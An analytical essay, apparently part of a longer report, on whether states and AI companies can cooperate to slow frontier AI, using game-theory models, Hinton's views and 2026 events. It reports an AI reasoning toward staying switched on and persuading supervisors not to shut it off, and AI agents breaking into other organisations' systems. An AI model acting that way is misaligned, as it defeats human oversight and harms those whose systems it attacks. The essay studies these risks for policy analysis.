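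In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is self-defeating under two assumptions made by its supporters. The first is that artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require superintelligence to arrive as a sudden leap and be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

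A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not. It might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. It might not know about the project, but a project needing so much electricity, equipment and staff is unlikely to stay secret. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety. Spies could also steal the system, which would remove the lead that justified the race.

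Even if no war comes, the winner could lose control of its system. That would be especially dangerous if the system could overpower any army, and a sudden leap in its abilities would leave little time to work out how to control it. If the winner keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as others, and the United States might lose its democracy even if it had raced to defend democracy.

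For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches this description only if the second state's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too, which helps explain why they think imperfect verification could be enough.

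Katzke and Futerman also want a stricter agreement than RAND's. In the RAND model, one of the countries is certain to build AGI, and cooperation only means building it at a safer pace. Katzke and Futerman want states not to build superintelligence at all, which would avoid the danger but also give up any benefits.

### Is AI a prisoner's dilemma?

In all the models, the answer depends on how the danger compares with the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when racing alone is worthwhile, assuming that winning is as good as losing is bad and that a disaster would cancel the prize. The chance of disaster must be below *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay notes that some heads of AI companies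 have put the risk at 10% or more.

It is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a writer who argued that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". That would be right if winning were at least as good as disaster is bad. Many people would reject that premise, since disaster could mean human extinction. But estimates of *V* can be as extreme as estimates of *D*. One reader replied that winning might decide how people use the resources of the whole universe, and that a leader might hope to avoid ageing and death.

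This is also a weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument. They claim that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. In the worked model, where disaster means a loss of 100 and winning means a gain of 40, that chance has to exceed 40%. If the loss is 1,000, it only has to exceed 4%. Their assumption that states care mainly about survival supports the claim, because it makes *D* (the loss from disaster) enormous and the gain from dominating others small. A government that also wants to dominate might prefer restraint only if the chance of disaster were much higher.

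Ash has a better argument about retaliation. A state can own nuclear weapons without using them and still strike back if attacked. In his view, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a state that holds back cannot answer a rival that succeeds in secret. The essay replies that the harm from losing the race, *L*, does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, because *L* does not affect whether a state gains by racing while its rival holds back. But *L* does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. In the worked model's stag hunt, it must be 50% confident when *L* is 40 and 83% confident when *L* is 120. In the earlier virus example, 20% was enough.

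Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum approach the dispute by revising a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it is left behind. They lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because AGI may not bring the dominance that its supporters expect, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

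Their numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but a state never does worse by racing at this step. If the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. The choice is then closer to one between joint restraint, worth 3, and joint racing, worth 1.

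In a 2025 paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that states were not really racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their models. In a 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, they still doubted that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, American talk of a race could start one. But outsiders cannot easily confirm what a government is doing in secret, and the two papers are not independent assessments because they share two authors.

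How much a state would gain by leading in AI is also uncertain. If capability grows in steps, a state one step ahead may gain little, and dominance may require a lead of many steps. Rivals can also steal models or train their own on the leader's outputs. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them, and the attacker can never test its plan in real conditions. In the same volume, Karl Mueller adds that a government might act on its fear of a first strike even if such a strike is technically impossible.

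Nobody can tell which game describes AI from the structure of the situation alone. Two governments may also be playing different games, with one preferring restraint and the other hoping to dominate. If even one state would race regardless of what others do, mutual restraint is impossible.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that a state should race if it thinks its rival probably will, which holds even if AI is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable for this reason. If falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good, each side would fear that the other was about to break the agreement and race ahead.

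Aschenbrenner also thought that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could give up part of its lead to do safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports the point about safety work. At the highest enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can adopt a safety level of only 0.2 without risking its lead, while one that is ahead by 0.6 can adopt 0.6.

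Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider and reject other arguments for speed. Researchers may learn how to make advanced AI safe mainly by studying advanced AI, and may need its help, so slowing down could delay safety work too. AGI could also cure diseases and raise incomes, and a delay would postpone these benefits. In the first case of the worked model, joint racing is worth −30 to each state. If it also brought each state 35 in earlier benefits, it would be worth 5. Both states would then prefer joint racing to joint restraint, a situation called deadlock.

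In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues instead that the greatest danger comes from a long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more open race might shorten that period and give states a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which states in a race have strong reasons to avoid.

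The claim that a lead makes a state safer has a similar weakness, because it applies only to a state that is well ahead and willing to slow down. A race tends to narrow the gap, and a government that has built its policy around speed may not want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also point out that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the winner's terms.

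Faster progress may not help safety research either. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Some protections also depend on laws, treaties and public debate, which cannot speed up in the same way. However, the argument from mistrust remains. If a government is certain that its rival will race, restraint may leave it exposed without preventing the disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

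### Firms and unequal rivals

Most of these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Firms have aims of their own, but Abraham and colleagues assume that a country guides its companies and can shift their resources from safety to speed. They also leave out additional states, differing beliefs about the danger, and the possibility that the country in second place learns easily from the first. If following is easy enough, being first may not be worth the risk.

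The models also tend to treat the rivals as equals, which may make agreement look easier than it is. In the earlier case, one racer creates a 20% chance of disaster and two create a 30% chance. If A would win 90% of the time when both race, its expected gain from the contest is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 40, or 32. After subtracting 30 for the danger, A gets 2 from joint racing and 0 from joint restraint, so this too is deadlock.

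B, by contrast, would get −62 by racing alongside A and −60 by holding back while A races, so it does better to hold back, even though joint restraint would give it 0. Because B would hold back anyway, it has less to offer A in exchange for an agreement, although it wants one more than A does.

B can still try to make racing less attractive. In the same example, A gains 20 by racing alone, so a believable threat of sabotage that would reduce A's payoff by more than 20 would remove its reason to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a similar system of deterrence, called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states would use sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles to stop any rival from building superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow a race for a time, but better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data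 centres, the obvious targets, unnecessary. If developers also learned to defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be an air or missile attack on a country that may have nuclear weapons.

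## Is losing control of AI a harm that every state wants to avoid?

Two governments can compete to build the best AI even though neither wants AI systems to take over. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this shared fear is strong enough to make rivals cooperate on that problem while they fight over others.

### Hinton's argument

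Geoffrey Hinton told Jin and Qian (2025) that all countries want to stop AI from taking control away from people, so a country that found a way to prevent this would gladly share it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes the basic rule behind his argument: "People cooperate when interests are aligned."

*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), published in December 2025, gives a fuller version of Hinton's argument. Hinton said that no government wants an AI takeover, and that the United States and China also both want to avoid making it easy to create new viruses with AI. He expects them to cooperate on both. On cyberattacks, fake videos and lethal autonomous weapons, he called their interests "anti-aligned" and saw "no way they're going to cooperate".

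Hinton expects AI to seek control because an agent pursuing a goal has to work out smaller goals first, as someone travelling to America first has to reach an airport. One of these smaller goals is staying switched on, since the agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off. Hinton doubts that an off switch would help, because a system much cleverer than its supervisors could talk them out of using it. He thinks researchers cannot build very intelligent AI that is unable to take control, so he wants them to build AI that does not seek it.

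Hinton considers the problem of making AI benign "more or less independent" of how to make it smarter. Each country could give a research institute access to its smartest system, and the institutes could share what they learned about making AI benign without revealing how the systems work. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he compared this to how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war.

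If Hinton is right that the problems are separate, sharing such a method is close to a case of harmony. The country that discovers it loses nothing by giving it away, and becomes safer if its rivals use it. Discovering the method would be a best-shot good, but using it would be closer to a weakest-link one, so Hinton's argument better explains why states would share the method than why they would all use it.

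Hinton's preferred solution also fits awkwardly with his argument. He wants AI to have something like maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. People would then be the babies, no longer in charge. A government that fears an AI takeover because it would lose power may not find a benevolent takeover much more attractive. The case for sharing does not depend on this method, but it needs one that governments are willing to use.

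### Four threats and whose interests they hurt

According to Fortune, Hinton distinguishes between people misusing AI and AI itself becoming a bad actor. Cooperation between states also depends on who is misusing AI. Every government wants to keep AI away from terrorists, but each also wants the best military AI for itself.

| Threat | Do states share an interest in preventing it? | Does it resemble the virus? |
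|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Mostly | Closely |
| Loss of control | Yes, but it comes from something they want | In part |
| Military use by a rival | No, apart from accidents | No |
| Economic displacement | Each state cares mainly about its own workers | Slightly |

Misuse by terrorists is the AI risk most like a pandemic, and it could even cause one. Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, writes that neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to use AI to create a virus. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva.

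Even if every state wants to avoid losing control of AI, the burden of preventing it may be uneven, as it was in controlling COVID-19. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes China as seeking worldwide use of its open-source models, while most American frontier models are closed. A developer cannot easily keep a model from criminals once anyone can download it, so strict limits would probably burden China more than the United States.

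Like the virus, loss of control of AI would benefit no state, and borders would offer even less protection against it. A rich country could keep the virus out for a while, but it probably could not keep out an AI system capable of overpowering governments. Each state therefore has more to gain from prevention than it had from pandemic control. Unlike the virus, however, this danger comes from a technology that states are trying to build.

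Military AI has no good counterpart in the pandemic, because masks and vaccines threatened nobody. Chan writes that China is very worried about American AI improving the weapons aimed at China, and that the United States has the same worry about Chinese AI.

Even enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intended, so Hinton goes too far when he rules out cooperation here. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite this case and a November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

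States' interests in preventing cyberattacks are similarly mixed. A government may want to break into a rival's networks, but it does not want an AI agent to break into its own companies' networks by accident. Chinese state media widely covered one such case in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company.

Economic displacement means people losing work to AI. Hinton told One Decision about his niece, who answers letters for a health service. AI cut the time per letter from 25 minutes to 5, so the service needs a fifth as many people for the same number of letters. He expects the rich to get richer and many people to lose their jobs. Most of this harm stays within each country, and so do remedies such as a universal basic income. A state has little reason to help prevent unemployment in a rival country, because it isn't directly hurt by it. But a state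 that slows the use of AI to protect jobs may lose business to countries that don't, which could discourage every country from slowing down.

### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui and Richardson, 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the United States and China in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems and about algorithmic transparency (being able to see how a system reaches its results). Both countries have good reason to want reliable products whether or not they fear losing control of AI, so this overlap is weak evidence of what either would give up to prevent that.

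The GCSP article finds governments converging on four more extreme dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably control. It calls the last the most debated. Governments are also converging on which systems need extra scrutiny. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier for systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations or more, and an American bill, still a discussion draft in June 2026, would use a similar threshold.

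Listing the same danger does not always mean that two sides share an interest. Two opposing armies would both list enemy tanks as a threat, and neither would give up its own. Cyberattacks and manipulation are on the GCSP list partly because governments fear that rivals will use AI against them. The overlap is better evidence of a shared interest when the danger is likely to come from a terrorist or an AI system acting on its own.

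The two governments also rank the risks differently. Chan writes that Beijing worries more about the political and social effects of AI than about human extinction, although concern about runaway AI is growing. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and a month later called for AI to remain under human control. In September President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy".

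That makes it hard to accept the claim in The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, a Hong Kong editorial of the same month, that the American and Chinese governments both recognise rogue AI as an existential threat to every state. Talks between the two countries' economic officials were then focused on financial stability and misuse by malign actors, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), which proposed adding loss of control. The governments had started with misuse, the threat that most resembles the virus.

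### The harm comes with the asset

States can all oppose an AI takeover and still disagree about how much progress to give up to avoid one, just as drivers who all want to avoid a crash disagree about speed limits. States did not face this choice with the virus, because it had no benefits to preserve.

Geoffrey Hinton told the podcast One Decision that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI will do wonderful things in health care and education, and he sees no chance of stopping its development. He therefore proposes only that states share a way of making AI benign, which they could do while still competing to build the most capable systems.

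This is a good reply if the method has few drawbacks. If it makes systems slower to build or less capable, a state that fears falling behind has the same reason to skip it as any other precaution. Some politicians also care which country a dangerous AI comes from. CBS News quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That preference is coherent for weapons but makes little sense for a system that has escaped everyone's control, because its American origin would no longer be of any use to the United States.

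Competition creates a further problem, because each state has reason to consider only the danger it adds. Suppose five states each add 4 percentage points to the chance of an AI takeover, for a total of 20%. Each state would lose 100 in a takeover and gains 10 from developing AI. If one state stops while the others continue, the chance falls to 16%. That state avoids an expected loss of 4 but gives up 10, so it is better off continuing. If all five continue for this reason, each ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, when each could have had 0 if they had all stopped.

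So a country can fear a takeover as much as everyone else does and still contribute to it. Every country in the example judges the danger correctly. If one country created the whole 20% risk by itself, it would stop, because its expected loss of 20 would exceed its gain of 10.

A reasonable objection is that the people who build AI would also suffer from a disaster, so their interests may not differ much from everyone else's. If competition were forcing them to take more risk than they wanted, they would probably ask for limits that apply to everyone, and in September 2026 some did. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the world should collectively slow development, and Chan notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, supported the idea.

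These statements suggest that the pressure is real, although asking for a limit is easier than accepting one. Amodei's proposal was about a shared danger, but he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, according to CBS News. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the governance of AI.

### Sharing safety work with a rival

Hinton's plan also depends on keeping safety separate from capability. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that researchers can always do this. They describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need advanced AI to work, and research on them can make AI more capable. For example, understanding better how a model reaches its answers helps people supervise it, but may also help them build more powerful applications.

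They list some work that researchers can clearly separate from capability, such as tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work entangled with capability, including technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Hinton most wants countries to share this kind of work, so the disagreement concerns the central part of his plan.

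The boundary is blurry, though. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an example of entanglement, but later mention interpretability tools among the things states might credibly separate from capability. The particular result probably matters more than the field it belongs to.

Suppose a country discovers a safety method that would lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% if a rival used it, and a disaster would do the country 100 units of harm. Sharing the method then prevents 10 units of expected harm. If the method also improves the rival's AI, and this does the country 4 units of harm, it should still share. If the improvement does 15 units of harm, the country should keep the method secret, even though secrecy makes a disaster more likely. Hinton assumes that the harm from improving a rival's AI is close to zero. The more a state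 cares about relative gains, the greater that harm will be.

A safety method that does not make AI more capable could still help a rival by making its systems more suitable for use. An army has reason to hold back AI it cannot trust, so better control might lead to more military AI. It might also make racing more tempting, because in the earlier race model, a large enough fall in the chance of disaster turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If both states were going to race anyway, the lower risk would make them much safer, but trust alone would no longer be enough for them to stop.

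Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety. They asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival more, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They judged research on verification and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for what a company's safety policy should contain. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so a rival can learn little from them. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own industry.

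Researchers working on verification look for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. These methods are unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. Cooperating on them still carries some risk, since inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or a partner might hide a flaw in the method that would later let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

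Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software for safety research, is useful for many other purposes, including making AI more capable. Evaluations, which test what a system can do, are also risky because testers looking for dangerous abilities try to make a model perform as well as possible, and their techniques may then improve it. Telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have built the instruction into some later systems. A rival could also use a test of cyberattack skills as a target when developing its own systems.

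No area in the study is free of risk, and the ratings depend on the details. Testing a model for biased content, for instance, reveals much less than testing it for cyberattack skills. The study did not assess how much cooperation would help, and training AI to be benign was not one of its four areas. It shows that rivals could share useful work related to Hinton's problem, but not whether they could safely share a solution.

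The early nuclear safety devices were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Nobody has yet found a method for preventing an AI takeover, so nobody knows whether it would be as simple. Scientists already work together more than their governments do. Since 2017, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than in any other country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

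### A threat to governments themselves

COVID-19 killed millions of people and ruined many businesses, but it did not threaten to replace governments. Some gained power by taking control of travel and public gatherings. An AI takeover would end governments' power. Leaders who tolerated great harm to their citizens might act faster to save the state, and this is probably the best reason to expect more cooperation on loss of control than there was on the virus.

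The Chinese government already acts firmly on AI that might threaten its rule. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers do not want AI to set off a mass movement that could topple the Communist Party. Developers have to register most new public AI models and get them through a series of tests before release. China can impose these rules alone, but it would need American cooperation to protect itself from a system that escapes from an American laboratory.

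AI may also strengthen governments long before it threatens them. Hinton told Zhao that a government in control of AI can very easily suppress dissent, in both the United States and China. A leader could therefore become more secure at home while the danger of an AI takeover grew. A government can also fear a foreign rival as much as it fears AI, and fear of a rival pushes it to build AI faster.

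Timing makes cooperation harder on AI than on a pandemic. In 2020 a government could wait for an outbreak and still save many lives by acting. If Hinton is right about how persuasive AI will become, a government that waited for a takeover to begin would be too late to stop it. States would have to cooperate before the event that would make their common interest obvious.

Hinton does not expect the United States to join while Trump is president. He suggests that some European countries, Singapore and South Korea could begin, perhaps with China as an important partner, and that the United States could join later. This group might discover a method, but it could not ensure that everyone used it, because the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. The American research institute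 in Hinton's plan would also need access to the country's smartest AI, which belongs to private firms.

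## What follows from private firms making the hazard?

Frontier AI, unlike a natural virus, has owners, investors and lobbyists. A government that wants to limit AI has to deal with companies that understand the technology better than its officials do and expect to make a great deal of money from it. But a government can order a company to stop, which it can't do with a virus, because a company has offices, managers and a bank account.

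### Power in private hands

In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that the most important divide in the politics of AI may be between governments and companies, rather than between the West and China, as people often describe it. The models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army, though he accepts that they may not match its economic or military power.

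Money and staff also moved toward industry. Chesterman wrote in an earlier Just Security essay, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades before.

Private spending has grown enormously since then. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, cites an estimate that the companies with the largest data centres would invest $527 billion in 2026. But by the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to invest about $725 billion (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

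Public budgets are far smaller than the $725 billion a year that the four companies invest. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which is less than the companies invest in two hours.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because checking a product costs much less than making it and most of the companies' money pays for data centres. The public figures are also a few years old. But a regulator needs computers and experts to test a frontier model, and most agencies have too few of both. Wilkinson and colleagues write that these agencies rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. This matters between states too, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies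 are doing can't promise other governments much about them.

Companies also spend money to influence the rules. The digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the advocacy group AI Now Institute, criticises Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that the company was not certain of this. Lobbying does not always succeed, and several American states have since passed laws on frontier AI.

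Even without lobbying, governments may hold back from regulating AI because they fear that strict rules will drive companies abroad. France and Germany persuaded the European Union to weaken its requirements for the most general AI models on these grounds. Chesterman considers such caution rational for small countries, which have little influence over global rules. During the pandemic a country with strict rules could also lose business, but countries were not competing to attract the virus itself, as they compete to attract AI companies.

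The fear of driving companies away is less convincing for the United States, since few other countries could offer them enough chips, electricity and skilled staff. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the research group AI Futures Project, claims that Washington could make American companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. China has shown that it can be much harsher with its companies. Between 2020 and 2023 it broke up large technology companies, including Alibaba, and accepted a fall of trillions of dollars in their market value.

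In the two countries that matter most, governments probably fail to restrain AI companies more because they are unwilling than because they are too weak. Investors are one reason. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A government that slowed the industry could therefore reduce the savings of millions of voters who have never worked for an AI company.

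### Stopping a hazard at its source

Private ownership also makes cooperation easier in one way. Frontier AI exists only because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, choose to build it, so fewer governments may need to act to control it. Stopping a pandemic takes effort from nearly every government, because an outbreak can begin almost anywhere and spread through any country that fails to control it.

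If each of 190 countries has an independent 99% chance of doing its part, the chance that all of them will is only about 15%. If only two countries matter, and each has a 90% chance, the chance that both will is 81%. Real disease control can survive some failures, so the actual difference is smaller, but an agreement between two states is still easier to negotiate than one among 190.

Having few parties makes an agreement easier to reach if they want one, but the two states are rivals and may not. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses.

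Other countries can't block an agreement between the two and have little influence over its terms. A United Nations advisory body looked at some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the G7 members belonged to all of them and more than a hundred states belonged to none. During the pandemic, even a poor country had some bargaining power, because an uncontrolled outbreak there could reach everyone else.

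States could also stop the hazard at its source by controlling the supply of specialised chips. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model, and a few companies, such as Nvidia and TSMC, supply them. Chesterman notes that chips are physical objects, so officials can inspect them, much as they inspect laboratories that handle dangerous substances. The chips might also help states check whether others are keeping their promises. A virus has no supply chain to control, because it copies itself in the people it infects.

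So far, though, the United States has used this control mainly to compete, restricting exports of advanced chips to stay ahead of China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* questions this approach with a model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four variables: the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists.

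Depending on these, both players pause, both race, or both would like to pause but fear being the only one. In the fourth case, which the modellers call subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The laggard stops doing this once it believes a catastrophe would be bad enough. Cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. In practice, chip controls may still give the leader more time, but they can't make a rival want restraint, and they may lead it to see talk of safety as a way to keep it behind.

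### When anyone can download the model

Controlling AI at the source becomes much harder when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Nobody can recall the copies, so published weights are the part of AI most like an escaped virus.

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on a general capability index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the firm's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The gap of about 12 points can't be converted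 precisely into months of lag, but Axios reported in July that China's open models were catching up.

Suppose a closed model becomes able to find dangerous flaws in the software that hospitals use. If open models are nine months behind, the hospitals have about nine months to fix the flaws before criminals can download a similar tool. Stricter rules for the closed model would not give the hospitals more time unless the rules also slowed the open models.

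Developers disagree about how to handle open-weight models. In July 2026, supporters published a letter describing these models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed it. Three days later, Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. It wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

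Open weights make it harder, but not impossible, to control AI through the companies that develop it. Training a model close to the frontier still takes a lot of chips, and the companies that publish the best open models are easy to identify. Governments could set conditions for publication, but China, which promotes its own open models abroad, would have to join in.

### The vaccine makers

Private firms were also important in the pandemic, but the vaccine makers produced the remedy. Governments wanted more vaccine sooner, so they bargained over who would be supplied first and whether other manufacturers could use the patents. When a government paid for more doses, both it and the company gained. A government that wants safer AI may need a company to delay or abandon a profitable product, which gives the company a reason to resist.

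More competition to develop a vaccine helps everyone, but more competition to develop advanced AI may make everyone less safe. If five vaccine projects each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. By the same calculation, if five AI developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 23%.

Sharing advanced AI also carries a risk that sharing vaccines did not. When poorer countries asked for easier access to vaccine patents, they wanted something that would protect people. Many of these countries now worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse, but giving everyone access to a frontier model also gives it to criminals. Rich countries would therefore have a better reason to refuse than they had with vaccines, although they could also use this risk as an excuse to protect their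 companies.

The vaccine makers also had to satisfy regulators before they could sell a dose. AI companies still do much of their own safety testing, so they have far more say than the vaccine makers had in deciding when their products are safe enough to sell.

### What the companies did in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training and slowed its broader development work, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Path to Astra* that it stopped one part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

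After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in late September, according to the Associated Press.

These pauses show that a company can stop quickly when its own systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because a rival's systems misbehaved, or stay stopped while rivals overtook it. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

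On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported 1,224 signatures and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. The signatories included many senior researchers but hardly anyone from xAI.

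The modest request helped attract signatures. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it too modest. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed in a similar way about its safety. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories also disagreed among themselves. The letter is therefore better evidence that people in the industry want the option of slowing down than that they agree on when to use it.

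The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios calls it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Anthropic stated in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If it meant this, and the others would do likewise, the companies mainly need a way to trust each other.

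American competition law may stop AI developers from making an agreement even if they trust each other. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Under one proposed scheme, each developer would test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models.

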